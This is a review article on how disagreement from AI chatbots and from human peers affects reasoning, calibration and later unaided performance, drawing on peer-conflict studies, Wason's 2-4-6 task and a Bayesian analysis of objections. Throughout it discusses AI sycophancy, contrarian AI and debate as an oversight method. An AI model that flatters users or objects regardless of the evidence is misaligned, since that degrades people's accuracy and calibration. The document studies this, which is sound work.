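# Disagreement from AI partners and its effect on human reasoning over time

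## What counts as disagreement and as better reasoning

Disagreement here means that a partner states or argues for a position that conflicts with the one a person has expressed. People now use chatbots built on large language models to check arguments, settle factual questions and think through decisions. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists study how such disagreement affects the person's thinking, both within a conversation and over weeks of use. The subject also matters for AI safety, because people who supervise advanced AI systems have to judge arguments from systems that may know more than they do.

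A student might tell a chatbot that one half plus one third makes two fifths, because you add the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. The chatbot might agree and praise the method. It might reply only that this is wrong and the answer is five sixths. Or it might object and explain that two fifths is less than one half, so it cannot be the sum of a half and a third, and that the fractions need a common denominator (three sixths plus two sixths) before the student can add them. Both objections are correct and give the student the same answer.

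### Four outcomes

If the student writes down five sixths, her answer is now more accurate. Many studies measure only that, but at least three other things could also have changed.

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. Someone who is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers should get about eighty of them right. The student could leave with a correct answer but an unjustified certainty that she understands fractions.

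Durability is whether a corrected belief lasts, for example whether someone who has learned that a half and a third make five sixths still thinks so a month later. Old errors often survive correction. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the "continued influence effect", in which a false claim goes on shaping people's reasoning after an explicit retraction.

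Unaided performance is how well a person reasons later, without the AI. If the student has to add one quarter and two fifths without the chatbot, she may remember the earlier correction, five sixths, and still answer three ninths, because she has kept the faulty method as well.

A person can become more accurate with an AI's help today and do worse without it later. If the AI corrects a student's answer without an explanation, she doesn't have to find out why her method fails, and that work might have taught her the right one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment close to this case. Its 354 participants worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that had each solution in its instructions, so they could get it by typing "answer?". On later problems without the assistant, this group did worse than the control group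 and persisted less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues, which gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Their practice performance rose by 48%, but their unaided exam performance was 17% below the control group's.

Those assistants supplied answers on request and did not contest users' views. Rani and colleagues tested something closer to disagreement. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake and then discussed them with a chatbot, which argued against wrong verdicts and supported right ones. Accuracy on the discussed items rose by about 21 percentage points. On new items, which participants judged alone straight after the conversations, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The study had no comparison group without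 AI, so tiredness or boredom with the task may explain part of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

AI assistance does not always harm later unassisted performance, even when its benefit doesn't last. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that in a board game scored out of 64 discs, assisted players averaged 27.26 discs, compared with 21.52 for the baseline group. Once the assistant was gone, the difference shrank to a quarter of a disc per game, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

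Measuring unaided performance properly takes some care. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets three requirements for the later test: no AI, new claims, and a delay. With old claims the test might measure only memory for the correction, and without a delay a brief effect could pass for a lasting one. Trattner then defines an "epistemic transfer effect", which in simplified form is

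ETE(c, k) = E[Y(c) − Y(k)]

Here Y is a person's accuracy on new claims at the delayed test, c is earlier practice with the AI, k is some comparison activity, and E is the average over people and claims. The choice of k can change the sign of the result. The student with the chatbot may score higher than a classmate who did no fractions but lower than one who spent the same half hour practising alone. That lower score would not mean that she had become worse than she was before.

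Assisted results can also mislead people about their own ability. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people systematically scored higher with AI than they later did alone. Anyone who judges their own skill by the assisted score will therefore be overconfident, even if the assisted answers were accurate.

### Agreement and objection, warranted or not

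Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or affirm a user when the evidence does not warrant it. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for it in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. The user must have expressed a belief, preference or self-image, the reply must shift towards it, and the shift must compromise truthfulness, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Warmth and politeness alone do not qualify, nor does genuine agreement. A reply can be sycophantic without containing a false sentence, for instance when it builds on a doubtful premise without examining it.

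A contrarian AI objects whether the user is right or wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a subtraction problem to distinguish this from correct disagreement. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 6, the model is right to disagree. If the user correctly believes the answer is 6 and the model answers 5, the model is wrong to disagree. Counting how often a model disagrees would score these two replies the same. Efforts to reduce sycophancy can go too far. *SWAY* (2026) reports that one mitigation pushed Claude Haiku into "anti-sycophancy" when users stated their claims with medium or high commitment.

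AI replies often fall between agreement and objection. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven language models with false statements in five languages, mostly inside ordinary requests, such as a student asking for search terms or a professor asking for papers. Of the replies to these requests, about 65% contained some pushback and 29.4% mixed pushback with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of mixed replies was 60.1%. An experiment with 300 people suggests that pushback this ambiguous may fail to correct the reader's mistake. Users can therefore miss an objection that appears in the transcript, which is a reason to record how explicit an objection was as well as whether it occurred.

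### Disagreement on the evidence and disagreement by assignment

An AI may contradict a user because it assesses the evidence differently, or because a developer or experimenter has instructed it to take the other side. These cases differ in whether the AI would still object if the user were right. The distinction doesn't require the AI to hold beliefs as a person does.

Experiments with AI use both kinds. The chatbot in the news study opposed users only when they had misjudged an item. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic and a neutral AI with a "challenging" one, which was instructed to question users' views and offer counterarguments. The topics were personal dilemmas, which often have no correct answer to check against. The two designs test somewhat different things, though both are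 called disagreement.

People can respond differently to the same objection depending on whether the person raising it is sincere. A researcher's first-hand account in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. All of them favoured a low sum. The messages they saw were scripted, and in them one supposed member argued for a high sum. This member made the same arguments either out of conviction or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. People who faced the sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and weighed both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly found further support for what they already believed.

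*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three versions of devil's advocacy. In one version, the advocate really held the assigned position and the group knew it. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), a study of 201 employees and managers, real differences of opinion also did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for information.

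It is unclear how far this effect carries over to chatbots. The account in Spirituality & Health attributes it partly to the dissenter's courage and partly to the fact that nobody can talk a role-player out of a role. Courage has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot, and users may not know what instructions the chatbot has received. These studies also measured thoughts, solutions and information search during a single exercise, not how well people reasoned afterwards.

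Assigned disagreement matters for AI safety because researchers have proposed it as a way to supervise AI. Scalable oversight refers to methods people use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The overseer must reach sound judgements with help from systems that may be more capable than the overseer and may be wrong. In one such method, called debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the flaws in the other's case, so that the judge can decide well without having to find those flaws alone.

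### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The effect of an objection on someone's reasoning is easier to see in a problem with a definite answer and a tempting mistake. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, devised one that researchers still use. Wason saw 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time and told each that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. To discover the rule, the student wrote down other sets of three numbers, called triples, with a reason for each. After every triple, Wason said whether it conformed. Students were to announce a rule only when they felt "highly confident". If the rule was wrong, Wason told them so and they continued until they found the correct one, gave up or passed 45 minutes.

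The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most people think of something narrower, such as numbers going up by two.

One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told "yes" each time, and announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. That was wrong, so she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number was the average of the outer two, which was also wrong. Her next two announcements also described evenly spaced numbers. She had not tried unequal gaps until then, when she tried 1-4-9, and she had the rule after 17 minutes.

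Six of the 29 participants gave the correct rule at their first announcement. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 eventually found it. The six tested an average of eight triples before announcing a rule, while those whose first rule was wrong averaged fewer than four. The six also tried many more triples that did not fit their working hypothesis.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, named the common approach the positive test strategy, in which people examine cases where they expect the answer to be yes. They also showed why it fails here. Only a triple that fits either the student's guess or the hidden rule, but not both, can refute the guess. Every triple that goes up by two is also increasing, so 6-8-10 or any other triple that fits the guess must get a "yes". The student has to try a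 triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 2-4-7, which also gets a "yes" and so refutes the guess.

Klayman and Ha did not regard positive testing as irrational, and their argument weakens the common reading of the task as proof of a general confirmation bias. If the hidden rule had been narrower than the guess, such as consecutive even numbers, a positive test like 1-3-5 would have exposed the error at once, and testing outside the guess would have been useless. Wason chose a rule for which the usual strategy fails, so the experiment shows only that people seldom notice when they are in that situation.

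It also contains a small test of objection without reasons. Thirteen students announced exactly one wrong rule. After hearing only that it was incorrect, ten announced the correct rule next, and the other three made no further announcements. After more than half of all wrong announcements, though, the next triple fitted the rejected rule, and some students just reworded the same rule.

Later experiments added a partner to the task. Some pair people with human partners of differing competence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) have a chatbot supply the triples. The task is useful here because the correct rule is known and people state their hypotheses. However, it measures accuracy on one puzzle, and finding the rule does not show that a person will test their next guess any better.

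### One session and many

The median participant in the Batista and Griffiths experiment finished in 5.4 minutes. That is short, but one sitting is the usual length. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues define a session as an uninterrupted period in which a user converses with a chatbot, and

 argue in *Long-term Measurements* (2026) that safety evaluations mostly look at one such period, although some effects surface only with prolonged use. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) makes a similar complaint: most studies cover hours or weeks, while people's actual engagement with these systems develops over months or years.

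Repeated correction could improve a person's reasoning or weaken it. A student whom a chatbot corrects every day might learn to check whether an answer is even possible, and eventually do so before asking. She might instead stop checking because she expects the chatbot to catch her mistakes. These two outcomes would look the same on the first day, and in both cases her answers might stay accurate for as long as she had the chatbot.

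Longer studies have their own weaknesses. People drop out, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that those who stay may behave differently because they know researchers are logging their conversations. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people for their four-week study, but 28 left before the end, and the researchers excluded another ten for failing attention checks.

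## How disagreement between human peers produces learning

Psychologists studied disagreement and learning long before chatbots existed, mostly in pairs of children or students. Their account builds on Jean Piaget, who held that children revise their way of thinking when new information clashes with it. But children don't always encounter such information. A young child who thinks a row of counters holds more after someone spreads it out can keep thinking so, because nothing about the longer row contradicts the belief. In the 1970s, the social psychologists Willem Doise and Gabriel Mugny proposed that another person can provide the contradiction by giving a different answer. They called a clash between two people's answers to the same problem sociocognitive conflict. It raises doubt about the answer and about who is more competent.

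### Two doubts and what people do about them

Suppose the student who thinks a half and a third make two fifths is working with a classmate instead of a chatbot, and the classmate says five sixths. The student may wonder whether her answer is right, and also whether the classmate is better at mathematics than she is.

If she attends mainly to the first doubt, she is likely to go back to the fractions and examine both answers, which psychologists call epistemic regulation. If she attends mainly to the second, she may defend two fifths to show that she is right (competitive regulation), or yield and write down five sixths without working through the reasons (protective regulation). If she yields, she gets the correct answer but keeps her faulty method.

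Researchers usually tell these responses apart with questionnaires in which people rate how well each statement describes what they did when they disagreed. The statements below are slightly reworded from scales by Darnon, Muller and colleagues (2006) and Sommet and colleagues (2014).

| Regulation | What people report |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | Going over the text again to understand it better; looking for a solution that combines both views; asking when each view would help |
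| Competitive | Holding on to their first position; trying to show that they were right; trying to show that the partner was wrong |
| Protective | Thinking that the partner was surely more correct; going along with the partner's proposal; adopting the partner's way of seeing things |

These ratings rely on people noticing and admitting what they did, and someone who simply gave in may remember having thought it over.

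*Conflits et apprentissage*, a French-language review of this research by Buchs, Darnon and colleagues, summarises why Doise and Mugny expected such a clash to help. The child discovers that there is another answer. The partner's explanation may contain something the child had not considered, and both children keep working on the problem because they want to settle it. They then learn to do alone what they first did together. The theory therefore predicts better unaided reasoning later, as well as a better answer during the joint task.

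### Conflict or copying

A simpler explanation is that children improve with a partner by copying the partner's better answer. Doise and Mugny tested this with partners who had no better answer.

In a 1978 experiment, children at different levels on Piaget's tasks worked in pairs. The less advanced child progressed when the partner left room for real negotiation. Copying might explain that progress, but the somewhat more advanced child also progressed, despite having nothing to gain by copying. In an experiment published the next year, two children at the same low level sat facing each other and placed objects in a spatial task. Each child went by their own left and right, so they gave conflicting answers, both wrong. Both children still progressed on a later test that each took alone, and they gained more than children who experienced the two viewpoints by themselves. Mugny, Lévy and Doise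 even found progress in children who had encountered an answer more mistaken than their own.

Ames and Murray (1982) studied children who failed conservation tasks, which test whether a child understands that pouring water into a taller glass leaves the amount unchanged. These children made progress after disagreeing with a partner who was also wrong, a finding usually known by the paper's title, *When two wrongs make a right*. Buchs and colleagues report that the children gained more from interacting with a partner than from contradictory information alone.

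Older students show something similar. Schwarz, Neuman and Biezuner studied low-achieving tenth-graders who had trouble comparing decimals in *Two wrongs may make a right ... If they argue together!* (2000). Some students think that 0.15 is larger than 0.4 because 15 is larger than 4, while others think that a longer decimal is always smaller. Each rule gives the right answer on some pairs of numbers where the other fails, so students who use different rules will disagree on those pairs, and checking them with a calculator will show that both rules are wrong.

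Schwarz and colleagues formed seven pairs in which the two students had different faulty rules, and tested everyone individually two days later. In these pairs, at least one student had moved from wrong to right. Students whose partner had the same faulty rule did not change. Of the four wrong students who had worked with a correct partner, only one became right. These samples are very small, but a replication with 72 students confirmed the main effect. They concluded that two wrong students can help each other if they disagree, use different strategies and can test their hypotheses.

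The claim remains controversial. McBride (1991), in *Conservation through conflict*, read stories to 136 children aged five to eight. In some of the stories, two characters argued for opposite wrong answers to a conservation problem. This made the problem easier for children when it concerned length, but not when it concerned liquid. The contradiction also doesn't have to come from a peer. Druyan (2001), in *A comparison of four types of cognitive conflict*, gave 395 children balance problems and compared conflict with a peer, conflict with an adult, and two kinds of physical conflict. Feeling the conflict through their own movement was the most effective way to get preschoolers to consider distance as well as weight.

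So copying cannot explain all of the progress. It is harder to show that conflict itself helps, apart from the information that comes with it, since even a wrong partner exposes the learner to a different way of approaching the problem.

### Objecting to the answer or to the person

If doubt about competence gets in the way of learning, the wording of an objection should matter even when its content stays the same. Darnon, Doll and Butera (2007) tested this in *Dealing with a disagreeing partner* with 34 French psychology students. Each read a text on social categorisation in four parts, answered a question after each part, and sent the answer by computer to a fictitious partner, whose scripted replies disagreed three times and agreed once.

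For half of the students, the objections were about the text. On one question, the supposed partner wrote of two experimental conditions, "I thought 'randomly assigned' and 'not classified' were identical." For the other half, the same point began with "No, you didn't get it."

Students whose partner questioned their competence rated the amount of disagreement higher than students whose partner raised objections about the text (4.82 against 3.35 on a seven-point scale), although everyone had met exactly three disagreements. They also felt that the partner threatened their competence more (4.20 against 2.82). Both groups replied about equally often. On average, 29.9% of a student's replies to objections about the text expressed self-doubt, compared with 3.9% when the partner had questioned the student's competence. Students also justified their answers more often after objections about the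 text (in 74.5% of replies against 47.1%).

On a test straight afterwards, the group with objections about the text scored 2.15 out of 3 and the other group 1.49. The gap is sizeable, but it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < .10), and the test had only three questions. The two groups also reported similar amounts of epistemic regulation, which in theory should produce the difference in learning. Because every student met disagreement, the experiment cannot show whether a polite objection is better than none. Darnon, Buchs and Butera (2002) had earlier run an experiment that included a group without conflict, in which students whose partner had questioned their competence learned less than students who had met no disagreement.

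Before the 2007 experiment started, the students also saw a demonstration that two seemingly conflicting views can both be right. Two of them looked into a box through different openings. One saw a square and the other a triangle, and they said the two answers were incompatible. The experimenter then took out a pyramid. Having just seen this, the students were probably readier than most people to find something useful in a conflicting view.

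### Wanting to understand and wanting to do well

The same objection can also help or hinder depending on what the person wants from the task. A mastery goal is the wish to understand something, and a performance goal is the wish to show ability or get a good mark. In *Achievement Goals in Social Interactions*, Darnon, Butera and Harackiewicz (2007) divided 78 psychology students into three groups before they studied a text on eyewitness testimony. They told the first group it was there to learn (a mastery goal), told the second it was there to perform and would be graded (a performance goal), and gave the third no particular goal.

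Again a fictitious partner commented on each student's answers. The questions were easy enough for every student to answer correctly, so the partner was wrong whenever the two disagreed. For instance, when students wrote that a weapon makes witnesses remember less, the partner replied that a weapon would surely make witnesses more attentive, which is plausible but false.

Students then took a difficult twelve-question test that required them to apply the ideas to new situations, and took it again one to two weeks later. The scores below are averages of both attempts, on a scale from −3 to 12.

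| Goal | Partner disagreed | Partner agreed |
|---|---|---|
| To learn | 7.93 | 6.59 |
| To perform well | 5.66 | 7.15 |
| None given | 5.70 | 7.11 |

When the partner disagreed, students with a mastery goal learned clearly more than the other two groups. When the partner agreed, goals made no reliable difference. Across all students, disagreement neither helped nor harmed learning. It tended to help those who wanted to learn and to harm the rest, although these comparisons between disagreement and agreement did not quite reach significance. Students without instructions scored like those trying to impress. Darnon and colleagues suggest that universities already teach students to compare themselves with one another. It is not yet known whether people carry the same habit into a private conversation with a chatbot.

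Whatever their goal, students whose partner disagreed were more uncertain than those whose partner agreed (an average of 3.20 against 1.87 on a seven-point scale), reread the text more often (1.66 times against 0.33) and replied more. The goals therefore seem to have affected what students got out of rereading and replying, not whether they did so. Perhaps those with a mastery goal reread to check their understanding, and the others to find arguments against their partner. This experiment did not measure regulation, but in the 2006 study that supplied its questionnaire items, mastery goals were associated with epistemic regulation and performance goals with competitive regulation.

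Buchs and colleagues link protective regulation to a slightly different source: fear of failure and the wish not to look less competent than others. It also seems more common when a child works with an adult. The effect of a partner's higher competence comes up again with AI.

Students in this experiment who wanted to learn tended to benefit from the objections, even though the objections were false. That doesn't make false objections safe, because these students had started with the right answer and could return to the text at any time. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often has neither advantage.

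Teachers can build the aim of understanding into the exercise. In David and Roger Johnson's "constructive controversy" method, students work in groups of four. Two pairs prepare and present opposing positions, criticise each other's, swap sides, and then write a conclusion that all four accept. The Johnsons compared this with a contest in which a moderator declares a winner. According to Buchs and colleagues, the contest led to less exchange of information, less curiosity and less change of attitude, apparently because people who want to win become defensive.

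### Arguments and confidence

Groups often solve reasoning problems that most of their members get wrong alone. The members who are right may persuade the others with good arguments, or they may persuade them by sounding more confident. If confidence alone persuaded them, the others would adopt the correct answer without understanding why it is correct. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) compared the two explanations in four experiments, reported in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*.

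The first used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. After answering, 42 students read a printed transcript of a short argument that an earlier participant had given aloud, so they had no sign of how sure that person had been. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one in 40 cases and switched in 18 of them. Students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one in 35 cases and never switched.

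Participants in the second experiment read that Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. They had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, married Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading an argument for "yes", and 62 of them could then justify the new answer. Those who had been very sure of the wrong answer were as likely to change as those who had not. In a follow-up, Trouche and colleagues used the same argument with a similar-sounding problem for which it was invalid, and it persuaded only one person in 26, so people were evidently responding to the logic.

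In the third experiment, students tried the Linda problem alone, discussed it in groups of three to five, and then worked alone on two new problems. The correct answer to one of the new problems was "cannot be determined", so a student who had learned only to answer "yes" would get it wrong. Of the 87 students analyzed, 22% got the Linda problem right at first, 63% got it right after discussion, and 39% were right on the new problems.

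After the discussion, the students reasoned better alone than they had before it, so it had taught some of them the method. A score taken at the end of the discussion would have greatly overstated how many, because of the 55 students who left their group with the correct answer, 31 solved both new problems. All 11 groups in which somebody had started with the right answer adopted it, including several in which another member had been the most confident.

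The fourth experiment repeated the procedure with 151 ten-year-olds and three arithmetic problems. Some children discussed a problem in a group, and others heard the experimenter explain it. Among children whose group had come across the right answer, 63%, 56% and 44% later solved a new version of the three problems respectively. Among those who had heard the experimenter's explanation, 57%, 55% and 57% did, which was not significantly different. However, many groups never came across the right answer, and only 23%, 39% and 39% of all the children who had discussed a problem solved the new version. Peers can therefore explain a problem about as well as an adult can, but only if one of them knows the answer or works it out.

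Arguments did not always win. On a problem about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, the right answer prevailed in only 8 of the 13 groups where someone had it, and confidence seemed to matter much more. Trouche and colleagues suspect that children who were right found it hard to contradict a confident classmate who defended the intuitive answer. Good arguments can also teach people only if they already have the concepts those arguments use. In an experiment by Levin and Druyan (1993), which Trouche and colleagues also discuss, confident children talked others into a wrong answer. The problem required understanding the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which the children had probably never learned, so the arguments for the wrong answer may have been better.

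### Gains that appear weeks later

Conceptual change is a lasting reorganisation of how a person understands something, shown when they solve new problems without help. Trouche and colleagues gave people new problems but tested them immediately. Other researchers who tested people after a delay found that some of the benefit of peer discussion appeared only later.

Howe, McWilliam and Cross (2005) tested three explanations for these delayed gains in *Chance favours only the prepared mind*, a study of children aged 9 to 12 who discussed why things float or sink. Unhelpful fixed ideas might fade with time, children might keep reflecting after the discussion, or the discussion might prepare them to learn from later experiences. The results favoured only the last explanation. For example, a child who has argued over whether heavy things always sink might learn more from seeing a large log float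 the following week.

In two classroom studies in Chile, pupils whose lessons were designed to make them argue did better than other pupils on a delayed test, but not on an immediate one. In *The Effect of Peer-Group Argumentative Dialogue on Delayed Gains*, one teacher used such lessons for a unit on forces, while another taught it as usual. The 61 pupils, aged nine to ten, scored about the same straight after the unit, but those from the argumentative lessons did better on a later test. Because each group had only one teacher, the difference could be due to the teachers. The other study is stronger because it involved 187 pupils in eight schools, with four teachers using the special lessons and four teaching normally. Again, the advantage emerged only between the immediate and the delayed test.

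In that larger study's special lessons, pupils who formulated more counterarguments gained more by the delayed test, but the number they heard made no difference. This is a correlation, and pupils who produce counterarguments may differ from their classmates in other ways. Still, it casts some doubt on the idea that a chatbot can improve people's reasoning just by supplying objections, since chatbot users mostly read.

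Howe, summarizing earlier research, reports that exchanging differing opinions can improve individual understanding in middle to late childhood. Other evidence suggests that what individuals learn is unrelated to the conclusion their group reaches, so they might learn from a discussion even if the group ends it confused. If the same holds for AI, experiments that score people at the end of a conversation could miss a benefit or a harm.

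Research on university exams is less encouraging. In a two-stage exam, students answer questions alone and then answer some of them again in a group. *Examining the Impact of Collaborative Two-Stage Exams on Long-Term* (2017) compared group and individual retests 2.5, 7.5 or 10.5 weeks after the first test, and found that the advantage of the group retest shrank as the delay grew. *Retention following Two-Stage Collaborative Exams Depends on Timing and Student Performance* found relatively small benefits, which differed between stronger and weaker students. These results may differ from Howe's because students had little reason to return to the material after an exam. If discussion works by preparing people for later experience, its effect should fade without that experience. Students may also have agreed about many of the answers. Nobody has tested these explanations directly. Delayed growth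 has been found in some school science lessons, but it is not a general result of peer discussion.

### When conflicting information makes no difference

Much of this literature compares productive arguments with unproductive ones. A recent experiment tested whether people learn more just because new information contradicts what they have read before. In *Source memory and collaborative learning* (2026), 128 participants, mostly students, read one of two versions of an article about the extinction of the dinosaurs. One covered only the theory that a meteorite caused it, while the other presented the cause as disputed and strongly favoured volcanoes. Everyone then read the same short texts supporting the meteorite theory, supposedly from three fellow learners, and took an 18-question test on those texts.

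The first article changed beliefs as intended but made no significant difference to test scores (p = .63). But within the group that had read about the dispute, people who still leaned towards volcanoes after reading the partners' texts remembered those texts better. The claim that people who experienced stronger conflict learned more is based on this result.

The evidence for that claim is thin. The researchers measured conflict by subtracting each person's rating of the meteorite theory from their rating of the volcano theory, without asking anyone how much conflict they felt. This measure explained about 7% of the variation in scores (β = 0.26) in an unplanned analysis. The same measure taken before the partners' texts predicted nothing reliably. People who read carefully may simply have been harder to persuade. The test measured memory for the texts within a session of about an hour,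 so it provides little evidence about reasoning.

The null result is still informative. Participants read contradictory texts but could not reply, ask questions or test anything, and on average they were unsure whether the partners were real. The researchers suggest that epistemic regulation may have been missing. A chatbot that lists objections for a user to read would create much the same situation.

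More conflict does not always lead to more learning. Bearison, Magzamen and Filardo (1986) found that children progressed more than a control group only if they had between five and eight conflicts that included explanations. Damon and Killen (1982) found that children with more conflict made less progress, but their measure of conflict included acts of rejection. Darnon, Doll and Butera think that these acts were mostly aimed at the other child rather than at the problem.

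### Conditions for an AI partner

Together, these experiments suggest that people are most likely to learn from an objection under the following conditions. Researchers could use the transcript, the task instructions and later tests to check an AI partner against them.

1. The AI states an answer that conflicts with the user's and gives a reason that the user can follow without taking the AI's word for it.
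2. The objection concerns the problem. It contains no remark about the user's ability and no display of the AI's own.
3. The instructions present the task as a chance to understand something, with no grade, ranking or winner.
4. The user answers with reasons or counterarguments of their own. If the user only writes "you're right" or repeats the first answer, the transcript shows no sign of epistemic regulation.
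5. The user can test both answers, for instance with a calculator, a source text or a simple case.
6. A pre-test shows that the user already has the concepts on which the argument depends.
7. After the conversation, the user meets more material on the subject and has a chance to apply what came up.
8. The user solves new problems without the AI, both straight afterwards and some weeks later, and does better than similar people who worked alone or with an AI that agreed with them.

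## What information an AI's objection carries

A user who cannot check an AI's reasons has little evidence except the objection itself. How much the objection should change her mind depends on how often the AI objects to people who are wrong and how often to people who are right.

### Bayes' rule for an objection

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability after new evidence. Applied to an objection, it is

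P(right | objection) = P(objection | right) × P(right) / [P(objection | right) × P(right) + P(objection | wrong) × P(wrong)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(objection | right) is the probability that the AI objects when the user is right.

Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time. The AI objects to 80% of her wrong answers and to 10% of her right ones. After an objection, the probability that she is right is

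(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.38 ≈ 0.16

After agreement, it is

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87

The same result is easier to see by counting. Of her 100 answers, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The AI objects to 6 of the right answers and 32 of the wrong ones, so only 6 of its 38 objections are mistaken. If she changes her answer whenever it objects, she loses 6 right answers, gains 32, and ends up with 86 right instead of 60.

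The strength of an objection as evidence of a mistake depends on the ratio between the two rates, here eight to one. An AI that objected to only 8% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones would miss most mistakes, but each of its objections would be equally strong evidence. The user's starting confidence matters too. If she had good reason to be 99% sure of an answer, the same objection should lower her confidence only to about 93%.

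### An AI that always objects or always agrees

A contrarian AI objects to every answer, so both rates are 100%:

(1 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) = 0.6

If an AI objects to every answer, its objection doesn't change the probability that the user is right. The same is true of agreement from an AI that always agrees, and of an objection from an AI that objects to a random 30% of answers. In all three cases, the AI's response doesn't depend on whether the user is right.

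The harm comes when the user doesn't know this. The table shows what happens if she assumes each AI is the informative one and changes her answer whenever it objects.

| What the AI does | Her confidence in her first answer after the reply | How often that answer is right | Final answers right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 16% after an objection, 87% after agreement | 16% and 87% | 86 |
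| Always objects | 16% | 60% | 40 |
| Always agrees | 87% | 60% | 60 |

The AI that always agrees makes her much too sure of her answers, though she gets as many right as before. The contrarian AI also damages her calibration, and it lowers her accuracy because she gives up 60 right answers to correct 40 wrong ones.

Repetition can make this worse. If she starts out 95% sure and counts every objection to the same answer as new evidence, the first objection lowers her confidence to 70% and the second lowers it to 23%. A second objection from the same AI usually adds much less evidence than the first, because whatever caused the first probably caused the second.

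These figures account only for the fact that the AI objected. A reason the user can check is separate evidence. If a contrarian AI points out that two fifths is less than one half, the student from the first section can confirm this herself, and it counts against her answer whatever the AI's reason for mentioning it.

### How people respond to agreement and contradiction

People do not seem to weigh an AI's response according to the formula. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person pictured was over 21. They then saw an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. Across about 60,000 judgements, estimates moved towards the recommendation by an average of seven percentage points.

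People hardly changed a confident estimate when the recommendation confirmed it, but when the recommendation contradicted it, they changed it more than they changed estimates near the middle. An AI with fixed error rates, like the one in the worked example, should have much less effect on people who are nearly certain. The pattern also appeared among participants who had learned how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each recommendation.

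This doesn't prove they reasoned badly, because, as Kovach and colleagues point out, Bayes' rule gives no single correct answer when people don't know how a source produces its messages. But if chatbot users react the same way, a contrarian AI would most affect people with firm views, including those whose views are firm because they know the subject.

People can also treat agreement as informative when it isn't. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI combined several kinds of input, and some participants could see what each part of it recommended. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its parts agreed, so their agreement did not indicate accuracy. Yet when the parts agreed, participants overrode only 25% of the AI's wrong recommendations if they could see the agreement, compared with 37.5% if they could not. When the parts disagreed, participants overrode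 about 46% of wrong recommendations whether or not they could see the disagreement. The experiment tested agreement within the AI rather than with the user, but a sycophantic chatbot encourages the same mistake.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

An AI can also mislead a user through its choice of evidence, without giving a verdict. Batista and Griffiths analyse sycophancy in these terms. A user trying to discover a rule might have seen some initial evidence, d₀, and think several rules are possible. She tells the chatbot one of them, h*, and receives a new example, d₁.

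An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and picks from the examples that the true rule produces. As these accumulate, her beliefs move towards whichever of her candidate rules fits the truth best. A sycophantic chatbot picks an example that h* would produce. If she doesn't realise this, she treats the example as independent evidence and updates her beliefs as usual. The result is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

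Here p(h | d₀) is the probability she gives a rule h before the chatbot's example, and p(h | d₀, d₁) is the probability she gives it afterwards. E is the average over the rules users might state and the examples the chatbot might then show. The equation means that, on average, the example leaves each rule as probable as before.

The proof uses the fact that, averaged over users' guesses, the chatbot shows each example exactly as often as users expected from their original beliefs. That frequency is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and leave those beliefs unchanged, whatever the true rule is.

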